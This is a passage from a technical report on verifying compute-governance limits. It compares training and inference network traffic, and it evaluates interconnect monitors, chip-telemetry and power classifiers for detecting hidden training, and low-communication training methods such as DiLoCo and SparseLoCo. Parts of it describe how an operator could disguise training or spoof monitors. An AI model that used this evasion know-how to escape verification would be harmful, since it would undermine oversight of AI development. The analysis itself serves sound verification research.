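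A test at Meta supports the assumed speed. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports prefill times for Llama 3 405B on 128 H100s. A prompt of 128,000 tokens took 3.8 seconds, or about 34,000 tokens per second, which corresponds to 17 GB of cache per second. A prompt of one million tokens took 77 seconds, or about 7 GB of cache per second. Very long prompts produce cache more slowly because each new token has to be compared with many earlier ones.

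Qin and colleagues published a one-hour sample of 23,608 requests to Kimi, in which the average input was 8,590 tokens. The text of a prompt that long takes up about 17 KB, but its cache in Llama 3.1 405B would take up 4.4 GB. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, the text would cross the edge in about 0.14 seconds and the cache in almost ten hours.

The formulas from the previous section extend to this case. Let K be the bytes of cache per token. A pod in prefill reads F/(2P) tokens per second and sends K bytes for each, while a training pod sends F/(3B) bytes of gradients per second:

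Ratio of gradient traffic to cache traffic = 2P/(3BK)

For Llama 3.1 405B with 131,072 tokens per pod per step, the ratio is about 4. This is lower than the ratio of 6 above because the formula assumes that prefill uses the chips as efficiently as training does. As with text, faster chips do not change the ratio.

### Models with a smaller cache

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list and stores only that list. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at about 70 KB per token, roughly a seventh of Llama's. But the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so a pod processes many more tokens per second. LMSYS measured 52,300 input tokens per second per server on H100s. At that speed, a pod of 128 chips would send about 59 GB of cache per second, almost three times the figure for Llama.

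The comparison with training depends on the batch size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 10-second training step implies about 2.4 million tokens per pod, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 2.7. With the smaller batch in the Llama example, the ratio would be about 49, because the pod would exchange gradients far more often. Both ratios are far below the ratio of about 93,000 for text.

Newer chips raise the absolute figures. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that a system of Nvidia GB200 chips processed 18,471 input tokens per second per chip during prefill, with attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a full rack of 72 chips doing prefill would produce about 93 GB of cache per second.

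Hybrid models reduce the cache much further because only some of their layers keep keys and values for every earlier token. The other layers keep a fixed-size summary or look back over only a short stretch of text. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how quickly several models produce cache on a server of eight H200 chips. The table below shows its results for 32,000-token prompts, scaled up to 128 chips, alongside the calculated figures for Llama and DeepSeek.

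| Model | How it stores earlier tokens | Cache leaving a 128-chip prefill pod |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Keys and values in every layer | 21 GB per second |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1, at LMSYS' speed | Compressed list in every layer | 59 GB per second |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Keys and values in every layer | 120 GB per second |
| Qwen3-235B | Keys and values in every layer | 67 GB per second |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 17 GB per second |
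| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 9 GB per second |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid, with compression | 5 GB per second |

The first two rows differ from the others in chips, software and prompt lengths, so small differences between the two groups mean little. But even the lowest value is about 40,000 times the suggested cap.

Compression after prefill could lower these numbers again. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the transferred cache about twentyfold but lengthens prefill by 12 to 30 percent. If it worked equally well on Llama 3.1 405B, which is much larger than the models in the paper's comparisons, the pod would still send about 1 GB per second.

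Smaller caches have also encouraged engineers to send them further. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes placing prefill in one data centre and decode in another. In its case study, which uses a hybrid model with a trillion weights, 32 remote H200s handle prefill for prompts with more than about 19,400 new tokens, and a local cluster of 64 H20s does everything else. The H200s send an average of 13 gigabits per second over a 100-gigabit link. This average is calculated from a model of the whole system, using the hybrid model's measured speed and cache size. Under this design, a verifier could no longer assume that a data centre serving users exchanges little more than their prompts and answers with the outside.

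### What operators disclose about inference traffic

DeepSeek's inference service processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one 24-hour period, according to Analytics Vidhya's summary of statistics the company published. For 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%), the service reused a cache stored on disk instead of computing it again.

Atlas Cloud cites an average of 73,700 input tokens per second for each eight-chip server, including tokens whose cache was already in storage. By this report's rough estimate from that rate, 128 prefill chips would send about 83 GB per second to DeepSeek's decode machines and receive about 47 GB per second from storage. This assumes that DeepSeek sends the full cache and stores it at 16 bits per number. At 8 bits, both figures would be about half as large. Reusing stored caches saves computation but doesn't shrink the transfer to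 the decode machines, so a service can move more cache than its prefill computation alone would suggest.

One published figure does come from the network itself. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives a peak of more than 40 GiB (about 43 GB) per second for a single server looking up stored caches. This figure doesn't show the average or how far the data travelled.

There is little other public evidence about inference traffic. Moonshot's sample of requests contains only times, lengths and which blocks of text were repeated, and Qin and colleagues replayed it on a stand-in model to protect proprietary information. Meta describes inference messages of a few megabytes but gives no total for a service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published nothing comparable about the traffic between their inference machines. Most of the volumes above are therefore calculated by multiplying a known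 cache size by a known speed. They give a reliable indication of scale, but nobody outside these companies can check how often a cache leaves a group of 128 chips.

### Where the boundary would have to lie

The large gap holds only if the boundary encloses everything that works on a request: the prefill machines, the decode machines, all the experts and the store of earlier caches. Then only text, and occasionally the model's weights, would need to cross it. This would be true of LMSYS's 96-chip deployment in a pod of 128.

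Raising the cap to let caches through would defeat its purpose. The remote prefill cluster in *Prefill-as-a-Service* sends the equivalent of about 6.5 GB per second for 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart allow for methods that cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would reduce Llama's 131 GB per second to about 13 MB per second. A cap high enough to allow even a hybrid model's cache traffic would therefore not restrict training that used these methods.

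Confining each request to one pod has several drawbacks for the operator. One is that pods can no longer share caches. A conversation would have to return to the same pod each time to reuse its cache, and every pod would need its own copy of popular material, such as the instructions that precede all requests to an application. In Moonshot's data, more than half of the cached blocks were never reused, while some served tens of thousands of requests, which suggests that copying the most popular blocks to every pod would preserve part of the benefit. In the worst case, DeepSeek would lose all its stored caches and have to compute about 2.3 times as many input tokens. Routing by conversation should keep the actual loss well below that.

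Operators would also lose flexibility in matching machines to demand. The balance between long prompts and long answers changes during the day, but a pod of 16 servers can adjust its division between prefill and decode only in coarse steps, and it cannot use better-suited chips elsewhere. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that its mixed system would handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s alone, but only about 15% more for the same cost. The 15% figure is the better guide to what an operator would give up, though it comes from a comparison of two particular chips. Very long prompts would take longer to read if pods were much smaller than 128 chips. Yang and colleagues put the time to read 128,000 tokens at about 60 seconds on one server and 3.8 seconds on 16.

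Confining inference to pods of a given size would make little difference to some operators. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that separating prefill from decode can be counterproductive on one or a few servers, and that it helps less with smaller models or long answers. SemiAnalysis, however, finds that separation and wide expert parallelism can considerably improve performance per dollar. No published test compares a frontier service before and after such confinement, so the total penalty is unknown.

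Larger pods would ease these problems but weaken the restriction on training. A pod of 352 chips would hold both the prefill and the decode unit of DeepSeek's first published arrangement for V3, so no cache or expert traffic would cross its edge. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so one such pod would have about a sixth of the computing power used for training. If the training state fitted in its memory, the pod could repeat the run in roughly six times as long without sending gradients across its edge.

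## Experiments that measure both workloads on the same machines

When operators publish few measurements, researchers can run training and inference on one cluster and read the same counters for both. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did this with their prototype, in a study published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. On their cluster, training sent at least 100,000 times as much data between servers as text inference did, and a basic low-communication method did not reduce training traffic to the level of inference. But every model they served fit on a single server, and the calculations already predict a large gap in traffic between servers in that case.

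### Two servers with four chips

The cluster had two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, the Nvidia generation before the H100. Inside a server, the chips exchanged data at about 32 GB per second in each direction, roughly a twentieth of the speed inside a well-equipped training server. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB per second each way, joined the servers, so each server stood in for a pod.

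Two workloads represented forbidden training. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps on C4, a large public collection of web text. The other fine-tuned a small mixture-of-experts model, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call Mixtral 3.7B. Both used fully sharded data parallelism across all four chips, so neither server held a complete copy of the model.

Three workloads represented permitted inference. Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, ran on one server and answered text requests in up to 1,024 tokens. Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from short captions, and Wan2.2 generated video clips of about five seconds.

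A small monitoring program on each server read the network counters and sent them to a central database every 15 seconds. It recorded the bytes and packets that passed between the servers, a running total of those bytes, and the traffic inside each server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then averaged the readings over five minutes, about 20 at a time.

### What crossed the link

Both training runs averaged between 2 and 3 GB per second, up to a quarter of what the link can carry in one direction. Text inference averaged about 10 KB per second, with brief spikes as requests arrived. The training rate was therefore 200,000 to 300,000 times the inference rate. Another published graph shows training at only about 1 GB per second, which gives a more cautious ratio of 100,000.

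| Workload | Traffic between the servers | Multiple of a 1 MB per second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 2–3 GB per second | 2,000–3,000 |
| DiLoCo training, spikes | 0.15–0.20 GB per second | 150–200 |
| DiLoCo training, average over the run (calculated below) | about 20 MB per second | about 20 |
| Image generation, peaks | about 700 KB per second | 0.7 |
| Text inference, average | about 10 KB per second | 0.01 |

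In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's measurements, training at 2 to 3 GB per second was about 2,900 to 4,300 times the peak for image generation, or about three and a half orders of magnitude higher. Even the spikes in the DiLoCo run were more than 200 times as high as that peak. One of their captions understates the gap, saying that image generation stays "roughly an order of magnitude below training levels". However, image generation does come close to the proposed threshold, which matters more than the gap to an operator who wants to avoid false alarms.

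The inference figures depend on how many requests the servers received. In the comparison of text, images and video, text and image requests arrived every two seconds. A 500-word answer is about 3 KB, so answers alone would account for about 1.5 KB per second. Prompts, message headers and housekeeping traffic probably made up most of the rest. At the same request rate, a peak of 700 KB per second corresponds to about 1.4 MB per image, so the cluster would reach the threshold at about 0.7 images per second. A pod of 128 newer chips could generate images far faster than that. Video caused less trouble because each clip takes so much computation that the bursts are further apart. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend setting the limit according to the expected request rate and output size.

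They chose the 1 MB per second threshold for this cluster largely by inspecting the graphs. They would prefer to calculate the limit in advance, because the alternative is to run every kind of workload for long periods first. In the checking procedure they outline, the verifier proposes a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (1 MB per second is 8 megabits per second), and an operator whose inference needs more can negotiate a higher limit. The operator then installs the verifier's monitoring program and vouches that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings.

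Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest using the same figure as a hard limit, which they say would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The measured totals support this for ordinary training. One such run of Llama 3.1 8B sent more than 10 TB between the servers. Sending 10 TB takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB per second and would take about 116 days at 1 MB per second.

### The low-communication run

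To imitate an operator trying to avoid detection, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B again, this time with DiLoCo, and the two servers averaged their changes only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, to roughly 100 GB. The link was idle for most of the run, but the exchanges caused spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, which an alarm set at 1 MB per second easily detects.

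The average rate is a better guide to the margin than the height of the spikes. If the DiLoCo run also lasted about 83 minutes, its 100 GB of traffic averaged 20 MB per second (original calculation). That is about 2,000 times the traffic of text inference, but only 20 times the threshold and about 36 times the average rate allowed by the 2 GB hourly alarm. The true average may have been higher, since chips that wait less for the network probably finish sooner.

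A margin of 20 is uncomfortably small for a hard limit. At 1 MB per second, the 100 GB would take about 28 hours to cross the link, around 20 times the assumed length of the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could compensate for a limit by training longer, but they expect reasonable limits to slow training prohibitively, for example a hundredfold. By this estimate, their threshold would slow their own DiLoCo run much less than that. The cap of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest would slow it roughly 160-fold, since the same data would take about nine days to transfer.

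The margin should be wider for the large runs that most concern a verifier. The earlier calculation gave 131 GB per second for a 128-chip pod training Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing this by 500 leaves about 260 MB per second, or 260 times the threshold. A small cluster training a small model is a hard case for the mechanism, so the factor of 20 in the DiLoCo result understates the margin to expect in large-scale training.

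The hundredfold reduction is a rough measure of what DiLoCo itself achieves, because part of the saving came from rearranging the model. The ordinary run spread the model over both servers, so weights crossed the link at every step. In the DiLoCo run, each server held a whole replica, and only the averaged changes had to cross. The DiLoCo run was also short. If the spikes are five-minute averages, like the other published series, each one represents 45 to 60 GB, and two exchanges would account for the total.

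### How far the result carries

The main limitation is the choice of inference workloads. Because all of Llama 2 70B was on one server, activations, expert traffic and the KV cache did not need to cross the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production clusters often work differently, and that they did not account for KV caching.

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its cache takes up about 330 KB per token at 16 bits per number. If one server had handled prefill and the other decode, with a 1,000-token prompt arriving every two seconds, roughly 160 MB of cache would have crossed the link every second. That is as high as the DiLoCo spikes and about eight times the estimated DiLoCo average, so both workloads would have set off an alarm at 1 MB per second. The experiment therefore supports an interconnect limit only where the operator keeps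 each request inside one pod.

The experiment also did not compare training and inference for the same model. The text service ran a model almost nine times the size of the one in training, at a request rate the experimenters chose, while training ran as fast as the hardware allowed. A busier service would not change the conclusion for text, where the gap is five orders of magnitude, but it could change the conclusion for images, according to the request-rate calculation.

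The monitor is a prototype with weak security, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as "trivially spoofable". It runs as software on the operator's own servers, so the operator controls both the measurement and the report. It measures traffic on the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each server, but not on the management network or any less obvious channel. Hardware that cryptographically attests to the readings would be more secure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point to Amodo, a company that separately built a prototype using dedicated network processors to limit bandwidth. The 15-second readings are a smaller problem because, although an alarm based on them may miss short bursts, a running total still counts every byte and a hard limit does not depend on sampling.

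Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested a narrow range of training methods. They tried one basic version of DiLoCo and left more efficient methods, reinforcement learning and LoRA (which trains only a small set of added weights) for future work. They omitted research experiments, which use a large share of developers' chips, and scientific computing such as weather simulation. Some of these permitted uses may need a lot of traffic between servers, and it is not yet known how often they would trigger false alarms.

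### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Training leaves other traces besides traffic between servers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide through standard management software. The readings are how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a chip and the rest of its server. Software can collect these once a second without slowing the workload or exposing its code, data or weights.

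The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 are training, 352 are inference, and 185 are other computing, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari split the readings into 30-second windows and fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it only on runs that were not used to fit it.

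The classifier correctly identified whether a window showed training in 98.2% of cases. On the hardest kinds of disguised workload, which were not in its training data, accuracy was between 43% and 87%. It transferred well to new hardware, with accuracy of at least 99.4% when Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data and then tested the classifier on undisguised workloads on that chip.

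At these rates, continuous monitoring would produce many false alarms. The classifier mistook about 3% of windows without training for training. A day has 2,880 successive 30-second windows, so a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms daily if errors were spread evenly (original calculation). In practice, the errors probably cluster in a few workloads. A verifier could combine many windows before acting, or raise the classifier's confidence threshold for reporting training, though a higher threshold would miss more training.

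Communication seems to have played a minor part in the classifier's results. Only two of the nine readings, both for PCIe, measure it. The classifier uses 166 statistics computed from the nine readings, and by a count of the published list, about 27 of them, or a sixth, involve PCIe. Rahman and Tajdari do not report the classifier's accuracy without those 27, so the exact contribution of communication is unknown. To separate training from inference, their operational version discards absolute levels and uses how the readings rise, fall and repeat over time, so it relies more on these patterns than on how much data training moves.

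Rahman and Tajdari claim that the classifier learned to recognise the exchanges of weights and gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, during fully sharded training. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, which they list among the signals that a fuller monitor could add. The classifier can at most have detected indirect effects, such as changes in power while chips wait for data. All the tests ran on single servers with up to eight chips, so the study has no data on traffic between servers. It also did not include a service with many simultaneous users.

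The results are still useful to a verifier who fears that communication volumes will converge, because they suggest that training remains recognisable inside a pod, where an interconnect limit has no effect. The pattern over time appears to be essential. Rahman and Tajdari also tested a static measure on an H100, the amount of arithmetic per byte read from memory, and 101 of the 286 settings without any training fell within the range typical of training.

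A more detailed monitor might use patterns in the network traffic itself. In *Application identification in data centres*, Popeanga (2025) distinguished three data-centre applications with perfect accuracy using only features of their network traffic, such as packet lengths. None of the three was an AI training run, so the result shows only that the approach is plausible.

Chip telemetry has the same weakness as the MIRI prototype because software on the operator's machine reads the counters. In a proposal for a follow-up project, Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that an operator could exploit flaws in Nvidia's software or the operating system to insert false readings. The project would add external sensors, including thermal cameras, microphones and magnetic sensors, which do not depend on the monitored machine's own reports.

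Researchers are also studying power as a second signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulations of a whole data centre. They identified training by its alternation, roughly once a second, between computing, which draws more power, and communication, which draws less.

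## Algorithms that reduce communication in training

The traffic gap between training and inference is widest when replicas exchange full gradients at every step. Replicas can instead exchange updates less often, send smaller updates, or do both. The strongest published combinations reduce the data exchanged per training step by a factor of 400 to 1,700 and keep the loss (the model's prediction error) within about 1% of ordinary training. However, controlled tests of these combinations only cover models with up to 4 billion weights.

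### DiLoCo step by step

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for their low-communication run. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One round has four stages:

1. Every replica starts from the same weights.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own data for H steps. It uses AdamW, a common optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights).
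3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights, and the replicas average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

Replicas communicate only in the last two stages. The outer optimizer treats the average difference as if it were a gradient, and uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total of past averages so that the weights continue in directions that persist from round to round:

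Momentum = β × old momentum + average difference

New weights = starting weights − α × (average difference + β × momentum)

Suppose one weight starts the first round at 1.00 and two replicas finish at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.9, the outer optimizer sets it to about 0.88, a larger change than either replica made. Outer momentum produces this larger change. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it in a test with 512 million weights.

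Douillard and colleagues' main experiment used a model of 150 million weights, eight replicas and 500 local steps per round, so the replicas communicated 128 times over 64,000 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.) The comparison may favor DiLoCo, because the experimenters tuned the outer optimizer but kept the other training settings unchanged for the baseline's larger batch.

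Longer intervals cost some quality. With 1,000 local steps, perplexity was 2.9% higher than with 50, for a twentieth of the communication.

### How much traffic remains

Let c be the compression factor, so that c = 4 means each number takes 4 bits instead of 16. For a model with P weights, each exchange moves 2P/c bytes in each direction, once every H steps. With F again the pod's operations per second and B its tokens per step, the earlier formula for training traffic becomes:

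Average training traffic, each way = F/(3BHc) bytes per second

The ratio to text inference falls from P/(3B) to P/(3BHc).

Training a model with 1 billion weights and one-second steps would ordinarily send 2 GB per second. With H = 100 and c = 4, it would send 0.5 GB every 100 seconds, an average of 5 MB per second. The same settings would reduce the 131 GB per second calculated for Llama 3.1 405B to about 330 MB per second, which is still about 3,900 times the text traffic of a pod doing inference.

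The formula gives an average. Basic DiLoCo still sends a complete set of updates at the end of each round, and the replicas wait until it arrives. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that DiLoCo divides total traffic by H but leaves the peak unchanged.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each replica stores the shared starting weights and the outer momentum as well as its usual training state. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) reports a 66% increase in the memory needed for weights and optimizer state. This matters for an interconnect limit because a replica that no longer fits inside its pod must send activations across the pod's edge at every step. Operators can move most of the extra data to the server's main memory.

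### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, published in January 2025, makes three changes to the basic method.

The first lowers the peak communication rate. Replicas divide the model into fragments of a few layers and exchange one fragment at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the first fragment crosses the network at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still crosses once per 100 steps, so the total volume stays the same. The experiments used three-layer fragments, which reduced the peak eightfold in a 24-layer model.

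Overlapping communication with computation removes most of the waiting. A replica sends its fragment and keeps training, then blends the averaged result into its current weights one or more steps later. This does not change the volume either, but it allows a much slower link because the transfer can take a whole training step. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

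Only the third change, 4-bit updates, lowers the volume. Each replica converts its differences to 4-bit numbers before sending them, and the receiver adds them at 32 bits to avoid accumulating rounding errors. The smaller messages lower the peak further.

The main test compared the full method with data parallelism on a model of 1 billion weights, using two replicas and H = 100. Over 25 billion training tokens, data parallelism exchanged 441 TB and Streaming DiLoCo 1.10 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing only every 100 steps, which basic DiLoCo already allows, accounts for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of four matches the reduction from 16 bits to 4. The losses were 2.67 and 2.66, respectively. With ten times as many tokens, both methods reached a loss of 2.45, and Streaming DiLoCo did slightly better on two of three benchmarks and about two points worse on the third. In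 separate runs with the same interval, on models of up to 4 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo did slightly worse than data parallelism at small sizes, but its loss improved faster as the models grew.

Both the smaller total volume and the change in timing matter to a verifier. Streaming DiLoCo replaces the basic method's large bursts with many small exchanges, so measuring volume over a long period is more reliable than setting an alarm on the peak rate.

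### Loss at larger scale

Two replicas are an easy case, because averaging becomes harder as more replicas drift apart. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested one, two, four and eight replicas. They tuned DiLoCo and data parallelism separately for models from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, fitted scaling laws to the results, and used them to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. Replicas synchronised every 30 steps, and each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

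| Weights | Loss with data parallelism | DiLoCo, 2 replicas | DiLoCo, 4 replicas | DiLoCo, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two replicas it becomes a small advantage. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism, but the results for four replicas are less encouraging. Their fitted curves imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should match data parallelism at roughly 4 billion weights and beat it by about 0.35% at 10 billion (original calculation). In the actual runs, the penalty stayed at just under 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion weights. The discrepancy is small, and better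 settings might remove it, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty disappears with the dozens of replicas in a frontier run. For eight replicas, the curves cross at around 10 billion weights, but the study has no eight-replica run near that size.

Part of DiLoCo's advantage comes from its outer optimizer rather than from reduced communication. With a single replica, which exchanges nothing with others, the outer optimizer lowered the loss by 0.2% at 10 billion weights. A developer with fast links could get this benefit too. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, two replicas do equally well and four do about 0.5% worse.

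Two other results favour low-communication training. When Charles and colleagues lengthened the interval between synchronisations to as many as 300 steps, loss rose, but less in larger models. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than data parallelism could use, and the best batch size grew with the number of replicas. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data, and so fewer exchanges, which is how a run that synchronised every 30 steps could cut total communication more than a hundredfold.

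Later work tries to improve how replicas exchange updates. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats lower-quality averaging as the drawback of DiLoCo's reduced communication. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges during training. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) has each replica exchange updates with only one or two randomly chosen others, and tests this on models with 134 million and 551 million weights.

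### Performance after fine-tuning

Pre-training loss may not reveal damage that appears later. After pre-training, developers normally train a model on conversations and worked examples. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) followed a model through these stages in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers the whole process of building a chatbot, to train the model, which had about 550 million weights, with eight replicas. The replicas synchronised every 100 steps in pre-training and every 30 steps afterwards.

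Acker and colleagues compared a version that used data parallelism throughout, one that used DiLoCo throughout, and a hybrid that switched from DiLoCo to data parallelism after pre-training. The table gives scores after the final stage of fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Data parallelism | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
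| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

ARC-Easy and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options, so the DiLoCo and hybrid models scored no better than guessing. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations drift apart during local training, that averaging them produces an incoherent result, and that later training cannot repair it.

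Acker and colleagues observed the collapse in this experiment, but their explanation is a hypothesis, because they inferred the drift from scores and loss curves and did not measure the representations. Their DiLoCo model was also much weaker before fine-tuning, with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 above the baseline. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight replicas. The datasets and optimizers differ, and the nanochat run used a longer interval, but a gap three or four times as large suggests that poor settings may explain much of the failure. A weak pre-trained model could fail to learn from fine-tuning even if DiLoCo had not damaged its representations.

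The experiment does reveal a gap in the other evidence. Douillard, Charles and their colleagues evaluated models by loss and simple benchmarks straight after pre-training, so their results cannot rule out problems in later stages. Fine-tuning a well-tuned DiLoCo model with several billion weights would be more informative than another comparison of losses.

### Sending fewer and smaller numbers

Two kinds of compression make each update smaller. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, most commonly the k largest ("top-k").

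Both methods discard information. Error feedback limits the harm by saving whatever a replica did not send and adding it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Suppose a replica sends only values above 0.05, and one weight needs a change of 0.02 in every round. If 95% of the saved amount carries over each time, the stored value grows from 0.02 to 0.039 and then to 0.057, and the replica sends it in the third round.

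CocktailSGD, a 2023 method for fine-tuning over 500-megabit-per-second links, combined several of these techniques but, as Sarfi and colleagues note, did not also let replicas train alone between exchanges. Combining the two approaches proved difficult. Streaming DiLoCo found that using 4-bit numbers did not harm the model, but dropping values, even only the smallest, made it significantly worse.

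Sarfi and colleagues attribute this to DiLoCo's outer momentum, which keeps pushing the model in the directions of the few large values that were sent, until those directions dominate. Their method, SparseLoCo, removes the shared momentum and relies on each replica's error feedback, which serves much the same purpose because it also accumulates past changes.

SparseLoCo divides the model's weight matrices into blocks of 4,096 values. In the main test, eight replicas of a model with 512 million weights each sent 128 values per block, or about 3%, at 2 bits each.

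| Method | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Total per replica (calculated) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sends about 890 times less data in total than training with ordinary gradients, with almost the same loss. In a larger test with 2 billion weights, 16 replicas, 50 local steps and about 6% of values sent, its loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for data parallelism. The published message sizes imply a reduction of about 1,700-fold in that test (original calculation). *Covenant-72B* (2026) applies the method to a model with 72 billion weights, though not in a controlled comparison.

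These factors overstate the saving on a real network. In an ordinary all-reduce, chips add gradients together as they pass them along, so the traffic per replica hardly grows with the number of replicas. Sparse updates from different replicas contain values for different positions, and the simplest way to combine them is to send every update to every replica. If eight replicas pass messages around a ring, each one forwards seven updates, and the 890-fold reduction becomes about 220-fold. With 16 replicas, the larger test's 1,700-fold reduction becomes about 210-fold (original calculations). More efficient ways of adding sparse updates could recover some of the lost saving.

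Longer intervals also make updates harder to sparsify, because an update contains more that is worth sending after more local steps. With eight replicas, sending 3% of values every 15 steps gave a loss of 2.70, and sending 6% every 50 steps gave 2.79. The interval more than tripled, but traffic per step fell by only about 40% (original calculation). Multiplying the best interval from one experiment by the best compression from another would therefore exaggerate their combined savings.

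### Pipelines over slow links

None of these methods helps much when a single replica spans several pods, because activations must still cross the edge for every token.

Communication is easier to manage in larger models because wider layers require more computation for each byte sent. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes work proportional to n³, but each matrix contains only n² numbers to send. Ryabinin and colleagues called this the "square-cube law" in their 2023 paper on SWARM, a pipeline method for slow and unreliable links. In SWARM, several machines can perform each stage, and a machine passes its results to any available machine in the next stage, so one slow or failed machine does not stop the others.

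Recent research compresses the activations that pass between pipeline stages. Subspace Networks restrict these activations to a smaller set of directions, or subspace, so that fewer numbers can describe them. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) uses a learned subspace for the same purpose.

The earlier estimate of 690 MB per second for a pipeline split across pods is about twice the 330 MB per second for DiLoCo with H = 100 and 4-bit updates. If compression shortened each list of 16,384 activations to 164 numbers, pipeline traffic would fall to about 7 MB per second, roughly 80 times the text traffic of inference. The 7 MB per second is illustrative, not measured on a model of this size.

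Activations are harder to compress safely than weight updates. If compression drops part of a weight update, a replica can send that part in the next round because it applies to the same weights. Activations belong to particular tokens, so detail dropped from them is no longer useful once the next stage has processed those tokens.

### Is there a floor?

*The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest of the proven limits on how well machines can solve a problem together when they communicate only occasionally. In its setting, M machines communicate R times, and each computes K gradients in sequence between exchanges. The problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

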